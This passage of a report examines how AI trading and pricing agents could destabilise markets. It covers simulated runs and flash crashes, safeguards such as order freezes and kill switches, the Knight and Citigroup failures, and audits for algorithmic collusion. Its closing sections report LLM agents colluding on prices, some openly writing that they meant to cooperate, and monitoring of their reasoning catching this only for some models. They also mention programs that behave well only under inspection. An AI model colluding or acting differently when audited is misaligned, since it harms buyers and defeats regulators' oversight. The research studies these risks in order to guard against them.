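- In between, staying is best if the others stay, and redeeming is best if the others redeem.

The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose that redeeming pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, when there is a default. Staying is worth 1.35 on average. A program that starts with this correct estimate and has a learning rate of 0.15 lowers it to 1.15 after one default and 0.98 after two in a row. Because 0.98 is less than 1, the program then redeems,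 and once it stops experimenting, it never receives the payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate.

The same kind of bias led Dou and colleagues' trading programs to hold back. Those programs gained at other traders' expense, but here every investor is worse off, which Anand and colleagues call a "lose-lose" outcome.

LLM agents never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were in the intermediate range, some redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used an LLM to classify the agents' written reasoning, and found that the agents expected different things from the others. Nothing in the prompt favoured one expectation over the other. Copies of one model therefore don't always act alike, at least when the arguments are evenly balanced. The fund is still at risk, because it might survive if 40%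 of its investors leave but not if 50% do, and nobody can predict how many will.

Anand and colleagues then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about fundamentals. The LLM agents' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action, even though their information differed. In theory, private information gives each investor a reason to choose one expectation, and most choose the same one because all the signals are close to the truth. This makes the agents more predictable, but when the signals are bad it could turn a partial withdrawal into a full run. The Q-learning agents did not respond to the private information.

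### Following the crowd

The best evidence that AI might calm markets comes from the Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four LLMs. The asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and eight traders act one at a time. Each sees all earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds by ignoring its own hint and following the majority.

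In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades. It starts at 50 and reaches 84.5 after two purchases. A trader with a good hint should then value the asset at 92.7 and buy, while one with a bad hint should value it at 70 and sell, so following one's own hint is always the best choice. The LLM agents did this in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. In another version, where the price responds more slowly to trades, the agents followed their hints in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The agents disregarded their hints in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when the agents did so, they traded against the majority.

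The agents' reasoning makes this result less reassuring. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from the hint alone and ignored earlier trades. An agent that reasons this way avoids following the crowd because it learns nothing from other agents' trades. A good hint alone implies a value of 70, so the agent would sell at 84.5 even after a good hint. When the price responded slowly, following the crowd would have been the most profitable choice in over a third of decisions, but the agents never did it.

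Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding would be profitable. In the slow-price version, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Higher earnings would give trading firms a reason to train their agents to herd.

The experiment also leaves out the most obvious cause of simultaneous selling, which is that agents can read the same bad news and all sell without watching one another. In the experiment, each agent receives a separate hint and only one trades at a time. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when many firms use the same model, but one of their tests suggests a danger. When red stood for a good hint and green for a bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If many firms had relied on the older model,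 their agents could all have made the same mistake.

AI agents that behave alike could be a problem even in markets where they normally trade sensibly. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) finds that LLM agents rely more on fundamentals than people do and don't reproduce the large price bubbles seen in human experiments. Their strategies also vary less. This similarity should keep prices steady while the agents value an asset correctly, but if they all misjudge it, fewer traders will take the other side of their trades.

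### When a small fall becomes a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested what happens when LLM agents respond to a falling price. Wang and Saxena first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares of a stock, given its recent prices and the profit or loss so far. When there was no news, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the shares were worth 3% less than it had paid. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought more after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

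Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market whose agents buy and sell with the probabilities they had measured. It works as follows:

- One stock trades for an hour, and its true value stays at $100.
- Each second, the price changes in proportion to net orders, plus a small random amount. Price impact can rise up to fivefold when prices are volatile.
- Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.
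- Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. An agent that sells does so in a single order.

Ten minutes into the hour, an outside seller starts selling 200 shares a second and continues for ten minutes, for a total of 120,000 shares. Value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 below the true value. That gap is close to the average price fall of 2.6% in simulations without agents.

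The DeepSeek agents are now close to the 3% loss at which they are inclined to sell. If *n* of them sell within the same four minutes, they add 300*n* ÷ 240, or 1.25*n*, shares a second. The price then settles at roughly this distance below $100:

fall in dollars = (200 + 1.25*n*) ÷ 80

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%, which by this formula takes 160 sellers. With 200 agents in the market, four out of five would have to sell in the same four minutes, but with 300, just over half would be enough. In the simulations, 200 DeepSeek agents turned the 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 32% of runs, and 300 did so in 94%. With Gemini, 600 agents caused a crash in 58% of runs, and 800 did so in 92%. Luna agents made no difference, because they did not trade on price changes alone.

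The agents also deepened a crash that had already started. In a simulation of a crash like the one in May 2010, the price fell 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. The 400 agents sold two thirds of their owners' shares at least 5% below the true value, which left those owners 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. When the 400 agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, the price fell further, by 35.9%.

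Stop-loss orders made the crash worse when every agent had one. Wang and Saxena set each agent's order to sell after a 3% loss, and the price fell by more than half in all 150 runs, compared with a 2010-sized crash without the orders. This happened even though an automatic rule was freezing the agents' other orders. A stop-loss order would protect a single investor in an otherwise stable market, but here each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits.

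### How far to trust the simulated market

The exact percentages are uncertain because Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each market situation. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents caused a crash ranged from 40% to 100%. For 800 Gemini agents, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

The simulated market is also thin, since a sale of about $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. When the simulation had twice as many value traders, the price fell only 2.2% even with 400 DeepSeek agents, so this mechanism mainly threatens stocks that few people trade. In addition, the agents all hold the same stock and sell their entire position at once. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, but these are presumably spread over many stocks.

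However, the model is too optimistic about its value traders, who buy more as the price falls and never run out of money or doubt their estimate of the stock's value. In 2010, by contrast, many market makers withdrew.

### Would a mix of models help?

In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. One counterargument is that competing firms will choose different models and give them different instructions, so some agents will buy while others sell. Wang and Saxena varied the mix of agents in their simulations, which allows a partial test of this argument.

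| 400 agents in the market | Fall after a sale of 120,000 shares | Fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All DeepSeek, deciding every four minutes | 6.6% | 17.3% |
| All DeepSeek, deciding at intervals of one to ten minutes | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna in equal numbers | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| All DeepSeek, with five different investor profiles | 7.9% | 14.1% |

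Mixing the models reduced both falls, but the price still dropped further than it did without agents. Much of the benefit came from Luna, which did not sell just because the price changed. A market with only Luna agents would have done better than the mixture, since its results matched those without agents. How agents respond to falling prices therefore matters more than how many different models there are.

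Variety among agents can even make flash crashes more likely. Wang and Saxena gave Luna agents five investor profiles, including a long-term saver and a momentum trader, who follows recent price trends. The momentum traders sold as prices fell, and the smaller shock led to a flash crash in every run with 400 agents, though it had never led to one when all the Luna agents had the same prompt.

Mixing models also helps less when they all react in the same way. The three models reacted differently to falling prices, but all of them usually sold on news that regulators were investigating the company. In simulations where the bad news was true and the stock lost 8% of its value, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value.

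Other research suggests that such similarities between models are common. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that the stock-price predictions of eight LLMs tend to move together, and a study by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike after reading the same misleading commentary. They also cite a prediction-market study in which ten LLM forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then *n* of them are worth

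*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten are worth 1.4 when ρ is about 0.68, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. Forecasts are not trades, and firms with the same forecast may hold different positions, so trading could be less correlated than this. Still, a regulator that only counted the number of models in use would overestimate how much protection they provide.

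### How close is this to happening?

The Bank of England's warnings are mostly about what could happen if agents gain more control over trading. Breeden says trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she expects this could change quickly. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

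The committee's assessment that month still described the use of such agents in systemically important financial functions as limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published the month before, gives some idea of how much freedom financial firms allow their agents:

| Use of agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
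|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within set restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover financial services generally, so they don't show how many agents can place trades. Limited autonomy also doesn't rule out simultaneous selling, since the agents in Wang and Saxena's market could only trade a single stock within a position limit.

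In April 2026 Breeden told MPs that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). With the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank is also studying LLM agents that act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* aims to find out what makes such agents behave alike, whether they amplify stress, and how they compare with programs that follow simple rules. The comparison with simpler programs matters because the funds that got into trouble in August 2007 did not use LLMs.

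## Which safeguards limit damage in trading?

A safeguard against crashes can act inside the trading agent, at the firm that runs it, at the exchange, or across the whole financial system. A check close to the agent can stop a bad order before it reaches the market, but it usually doesn't account for what other agents are doing. An exchange receives everyone's orders, but most of its safeguards react only after prices have moved.

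### Limits that the model cannot override

A firm can prompt an LLM agent to stop trading after a 3% loss, but this works only if the model follows the instruction, and only once it has finished reasoning. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, and found that one decision took more than four minutes. A limit written in ordinary code takes effect immediately, whatever the model outputs. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. Seven had published code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, so a broker that deployed one might add its own limits.

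Wang and Saxena tested three controls in their simulated market:

- **News check.** An agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- **Hard limits.** Each agent may hold at most 300 shares and must stop trading once it has lost 3%.
- **Order freeze.** Agents may not place orders for ten minutes after the price falls, within a minute, by more than three times its typical one-minute movement in a calm market. The simulation's settings put that at roughly 15 cents on a $100 stock.

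The table shows the average fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The false headline said that regulators were investigating the company.

| | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| News check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

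The news check did nothing when the agents were reacting to prices. The hard limits took effect too late to prevent some of the sales triggered by headlines, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze worked in all three cases. The loss limit helped because it stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss, whereas stop-loss orders, which sell at that point, had made the simulated crash far worse.

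In the simulations where the bad news was true, the freeze did not appear to trap investors in a falling stock. Together with hard limits, it left the price within 0.1% of the stock's new value. Without these safeguards, the agents' owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares.

Freezes also interrupt ordinary trading. In a calm hour, the rule froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Loosening the trigger to five times the typical movement reduced these averages to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini.

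The larger doubt is whether enough buyers would remain during a freeze. The simulation's value traders never freeze, so the price recovers while the agents wait. In May 2010, many market makers' programs paused after sharp price moves, much as this rule requires, and their absence worsened the fall in individual shares. A freeze is therefore safer for agents that would otherwise sell than for agents meant to keep buying.

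### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Firms that trade automatically rely on testing and on pre-trade limits, which block an order before it reaches the market. They also need a kill switch, which cancels outstanding orders and stops new ones. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had gaps in all three safeguards.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to late July, when a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally counted the shares it traded to determine when to stop, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without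 retesting the function.

When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function, which kept sending small orders long after it had filled the originals. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions worth another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

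Several simple controls could have prevented this or cut it short:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the servers with those that had entered them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders.
- Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
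- Staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. They looked for the fault while it kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated the old function there too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the total value. Its price feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000,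 the number the trader expected.

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Limits on each stock | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

The trading program was supposed to spread the sales over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. By then, an index of European shares had briefly fallen just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

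The system warned the trader with 711 messages in a single window, but only the first 18 were visible, and the trader could dismiss all those that were not absolute blocks without scrolling down. The main missing control was an absolute limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had one, set at $4 billion, but the London desk had a limit of $2 billion per stock, which would allow almost $700 billion in a basket of 349 stocks.

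Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. Staff covering for the usual monitoring team did not act on 284 alerts about large orders because they were busy telephoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling.

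The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never followed an order through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about 94% of the mistaken order, while warnings that depended on someone reading them stopped almost none of it.

### What firms have to do

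The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. Firms must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight had concluded from its own assessment that it complied, but it had not considered what would happen if the servers malfunctioned.

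In the EU, the securities trading law MiFID II and the detailed standard RTS 6 require firms to test their trading algorithms before use and after any material change. Firms must also apply pre-trade limits and keep a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. Their systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority expects national supervisors to apply these rules. It is not binding. ESMA wrote it partly in response to the Nordic flash crash of May 2022, which happened on the day of Citigroup's error. Several points bear directly on AI agents:

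- Retraining a machine-learning component may count as a material change, and many small adjustments can add up to one.
- A firm remains responsible for an algorithm it buys from someone else, and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.
- Having a person approve each order does not exempt a firm if an algorithm chose the price, quantity or timing.

Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* notes that ESMA also expects limits to apply to the combined total of related orders, so that a firm cannot evade them by splitting a large order. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments.

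### When every firm passes its tests

These controls would probably have stopped the Knight and Citigroup errors, in which a single firm sent orders it did not intend. They are less useful when each firm's orders are reasonable and only the total is dangerous.

Suppose whenever a stock falls 1%, a firm's program sells enough to lower the price by another 0.02%. When the firm tests the program alone, a 1% fall becomes 1.02%, which looks harmless. If 40 firms run similar programs, a 1% fall leads to another 0.8%, then 0.64% and so on, for a total of 5%. With 50 firms, each fall causes another just as large, so the price keeps falling until something else stops it. A firm can't discover this by testing its own program, because it doesn't know how many others would sell at the same time.

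Pre-trade limits have the same weakness. In Wang and Saxena's market, each agent sells at most $30,000 of shares, and few brokers would consider an order that size dangerous. The EU's volume test does not address the problem either, because a program could pass it by sending sell orders twice as fast as before.

### Market-wide halts and price bands

A circuit breaker halts or limits trading once a price has moved by a set amount. Since 2013, US exchanges have based their market-wide version on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. Suppose the index closed at 6,000 yesterday:

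| Fall | Index level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt in all shares, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | trading ends for the day |

In May 2010, the first threshold for halting trading was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the crash did not reach. A similar crash would now trigger the 7% halt.

Individual stocks have price bands. For most large US stocks, trades cannot take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. For example, if a stock has been trading at $100 and a burst of selling would take it to $94, the price can fall only to $95, and trading pauses unless buyers push the price back up within 15 seconds.

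A slower fall can happen without triggering a pause. If the same stock falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average falls to $96.80 and the lower edge of the band falls to $91.96, so the price never reaches the edge. This is why Wang and Saxena's simulated price band did not start a pause in any of 300 runs with the false headline. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%. The band worked better in the faster, 2010-sized crash, where it paused trading twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

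### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

An investor who needs cash today and sees the market down 6.5% may sell immediately, before a halt at 7% stops trading. If many investors do this, their selling triggers a halt that was meant to be a last resort. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory of this "magnet effect" in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

In January 2016, investors in China seem to have rushed to sell before a new rule could stop trading. The rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the rule's first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. But share prices had been falling for other reasons too, so the rush to sell may not have been the main cause of the closures.

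Defenders of halts reply that China's thresholds were badly chosen. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from trading for the rest of the day. In the US, the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and even the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

The US market hit the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 and never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without it. The halts are also a weak test of the magnet effect, because three of the four came within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt.

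The five-second pause of May 2010 is further evidence that a halt can help, though other changes at the same time may have brought buyers back. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers to curb the kind of run they saw among their Q-learning investors, but their reported experiments do not include a circuit breaker.

### Trading in batches

Trading halts leave normal trading unchanged, whereas *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes changing how normal trading works. Exchanges currently process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.00 and a move in the futures market makes them worth $10.02. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine other firms try to buy. If all ten are equally fast, one of the nine buys the shares before the cancellation arrives 90% of the time. The market maker covers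 such losses by charging everyone more, and each firm has a reason to spend money on becoming slightly faster.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. This makes speed less valuable in two ways. With a tenth-of-a-second interval, a firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond, which happens one time in a thousand. If several firms want shares that are offered at $10.00 but now worth about $10.02, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about $10.02 and removes the bargain.

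There is good evidence that the speed race is costly. Budish and colleagues found that price gaps between the E-mini and the SPY fund lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit per gap hardly changed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found about one race a minute in each large stock in London Stock Exchange messages. They estimate that eliminating the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

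Neither study measures what happens when a market adopts batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading in March 2020, but it did so during the pandemic sell-off, which complicates any comparison. Batch auctions also make investors wait and leave them briefly unsure of the price. If only one exchange adopted them, it might lose business to rivals that trade continuously.

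It is less clear that batch auctions would prevent crashes. In the earlier order book, with bids for 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.98 and 500 at $9.00, a sale of 500 shares brought an average of $9.59 each. In a batch auction with the same bids, all 500 shares would sell for $9.00, because everyone trades at the price of the lowest bid needed to fill the order. The auction helps only if other buyers arrive during the interval, and a tenth of a second may be so short that only other programs can respond.

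### Testing the whole system

Supervisors cannot use any of these safeguards to predict how many agents would sell together. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as arguing that the question now includes whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do. Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* reports that she has also called for supervisors to stress-test disruptions that affect several firms at once, though she was speaking about cyber risk.

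A system-wide test of trading agents could work like this:

1. Give every firm's agents the same prices and news.
2. Collect the orders they would place.
3. Use a model of the market to calculate how the combined orders would move prices.
4. Show the agents the new prices and repeat.

The Bank ran a similar exercise with people, which ended in 2024. It asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to a severe market shock, then revised the scenario to reflect their combined reactions.

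Agents would be quicker to question, but the results might soon become outdated, since firms can change a model or prompt at any time. LLM agents' answers also vary, so each scenario would need many runs. Step 3 is the weakest because the outcome depends heavily on the assumed number of buyers, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulations.

### An emergency shutdown

In June 2026 Breeden said the Bank of England was also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Seers, 2026). She considers it unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does. She did not propose specific rules, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

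An exchange that wanted to stop only LLM trading could not tell from an order alone whether an LLM chose it. Stopping all automated trading would be simpler, but ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so a full shutdown would also remove most buyers. It could also interrupt trades halfway, leaving a firm that had bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares with a risk it never meant to take.

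Someone must also decide when to act. Citigroup took 14 minutes to cancel its order and Knight took 45 to stop its own, even though each firm had to deal only with its own systems. The worst of the 2010 fall in the E-mini took less than five minutes. An automatic trigger would be fast enough, but it would sometimes halt a healthy market, as the order freeze did during the calm hours in Wang and Saxena's study.

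A market-wide kill switch would also depend on firms being able to carry out the instruction. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures. Because many assets trade in several countries, trading could continue elsewhere after the Bank stopped it in London. A halt in one market can also disrupt others, as may have happened with sterling in 2016.

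## How can coordinated pricing be detected or designed out?

An exchange can halt trading when prices fall suddenly, but high prices from coordinated pricing come with no such signal. To find them, an authority has to examine price records, the pricing programs or the text that the programs write. The alternative is to change the programs or the market to make high prices less likely.

### Screening prices

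Price screening means searching price records for patterns that collusion tends to produce, such as rivals' prices rising together or hardly moving when costs change. Britain's CMA says it screens for algorithmic collusion and uses machine learning and AI agents in its wider screening. It treats the results as one part of the evidence. It also pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. It gives no figures for how often its screens are wrong.

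False alarms matter because collusion is presumably rare. Suppose 20 markets in 1,000 are collusive, and a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 16 collusive markets and 49 innocent ones, so about three quarters of the resulting investigations target innocent markets. Many innocent markets look suspicious because their sellers face the same conditions. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more in midweek without any agreement.

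Screens also miss some coordination. If two shops each hold a sale in half of all weeks and choose those weeks independently, bargain hunters find at least one sale in three-quarters of weeks. If the shops always choose the same weeks, bargain hunters find a sale in only half, yet each shop's own prices look the same. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) studies profitable coordination of this general kind and shows that tests of price levels cannot detect it. A test that wrongly flags 5% of competitive markets would flag only 5% of these coordinated ones. The paper suggests asking how many independent decision-makers a market has, because sellers who lawfully share software can leave the same traces as conspirators.

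### Mapping how programs react

An authority that can query the programs directly can learn more. If two programs remember only the last pair of prices, each pair leads to exactly one next pair. An auditor can draw every pair as a point, with an arrow to the next pair. With 15 possible prices, this "strategy graph" has 225 points. When programs punish a price cut and then return to a high price, many paths in the graph pass through the same few points and end at the same one.

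Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) tested this on Q-learning programs in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. Two features of the graph were strongly correlated with the profit index: the number of routes through the busiest point and the number of arrows leading into the resting prices. But the programs must stay frozen while the auditor maps them. An LLM agent that reads 100 past periods has far too many situations to map this way, and it may answer the same request differently each time.

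### Testing a seller's data for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses only the records a program keeps while it trades. They argue that a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, and that a firm could build a program that behaves well only under inspection, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

The simple test for regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version, calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more in the periods when the seller charged it. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers who always charge the monopoly price each have a regret of about 0.074 per period, which is the extra profit a seller could earn from the best undercut.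 If both charge the Nash price, regret is zero.

An example shows why the stricter version is needed. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and their competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise buyers who would pay no more than 0.50 for either product, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price for all buyers would have earned it more, so it passes the simple test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret counts that loss.

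The seller must record its price, its sales and the probability with which its program chose each price. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at a price it didn't charge from periods when the program chose that price. A price with a 5% chance of being chosen gets 20 times the weight, to make up for its rarity. The auditor needs neither the code nor the rivals' records. The original version required every price to have some chance of being chosen. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement, but for untested prices they assume the highest regret that the data allow.

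The amount of data is a serious obstacle. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of periods that is enough to pass sellers below a permitted regret and fail those above twice that level, with high probability. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, it is

(number of prices × highest price ÷ (lowest probability of any price × permitted regret))²

With 15 prices up to 1.97, a lowest probability of 1% and a permitted regret of 0.02, the formula gives about 22 billion periods. It covers the worst case, so a real test might need far fewer. Even so, Hartline and colleagues consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

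A seller passes the audit if its prices were close to the most profitable reply to its market for at least one cost that the auditor considers plausible. Colluding sellers can therefore pass when the range of plausible costs is too wide. For example, if both sellers charge the full cartel price of 1.925, that price would be the best reply for a seller whose costs are 1.53, so the cartel passes if the auditor knows only that costs lie between 1 and 1.60. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs precisely but passed when the range extended far above the true cost. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The coordination in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* passes too, because it adds no regret.

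The regret test doesn't depend on why prices are high, unlike an audit that forces a price cut and looks for retaliation. It can flag the seller described earlier who draws prices at random and never reacts, because that seller often charges far more than its best reply. It can also flag a program that keeps prices high by mistake. But a seller who merely prices badly also fails the test. Hartline and colleagues accept this drawback because good pricing methods are readily available and a firm gains nothing from using a bad one.

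### Reading what the agents write

LLM agents can explain their prices in words, which might make collusion easier to spot. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. Another LLM listed the causes and effects that each agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the agent's sales. Lee and Park then scored, from 0 to 1, how well this list matched the statistical links in the record of prices, sales and profits.

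| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Agreement between reasoning and behaviour, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Five other open models | −2.20 to −0.30 | −1.57 to −0.55 (four models) | 0.67 to 0.86 |

Inaccurate explanations were not a sign of high prices. GPT-5 gave the most accurate explanations of what influenced its prices and still earned well above the Nash profit, so an auditor who investigated only agents with unreliable explanations would have missed it.

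Looking for stated intentions worked better for some models. The Claude agents wrote that they meant to cooperate, and priced accordingly, so a reader could have identified the problem from the text alone. None of the open models used cooperative language, though Mistral's profits were above the Nash level in both markets. The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion is too strong for the Claude agents. But a method that works for one developer's models and fails for another's is not a reliable safeguard by itself. Tran and Yu found the opposite error in open models that wrote about price wars but never retaliated.

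Lee and Park's measure of intentions is also crude. They classified the text by keywords and counted a price as cooperative only if it was above the rival's previous price, so two agents that both stay at 1.90 would count as neutral. The three-seller results come from six runs per model and vary widely between runs.

### Rewarding sellers who cut prices

A platform such as Amazon can influence prices by choosing which sellers to show. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer buyers towards sellers who cut their prices.

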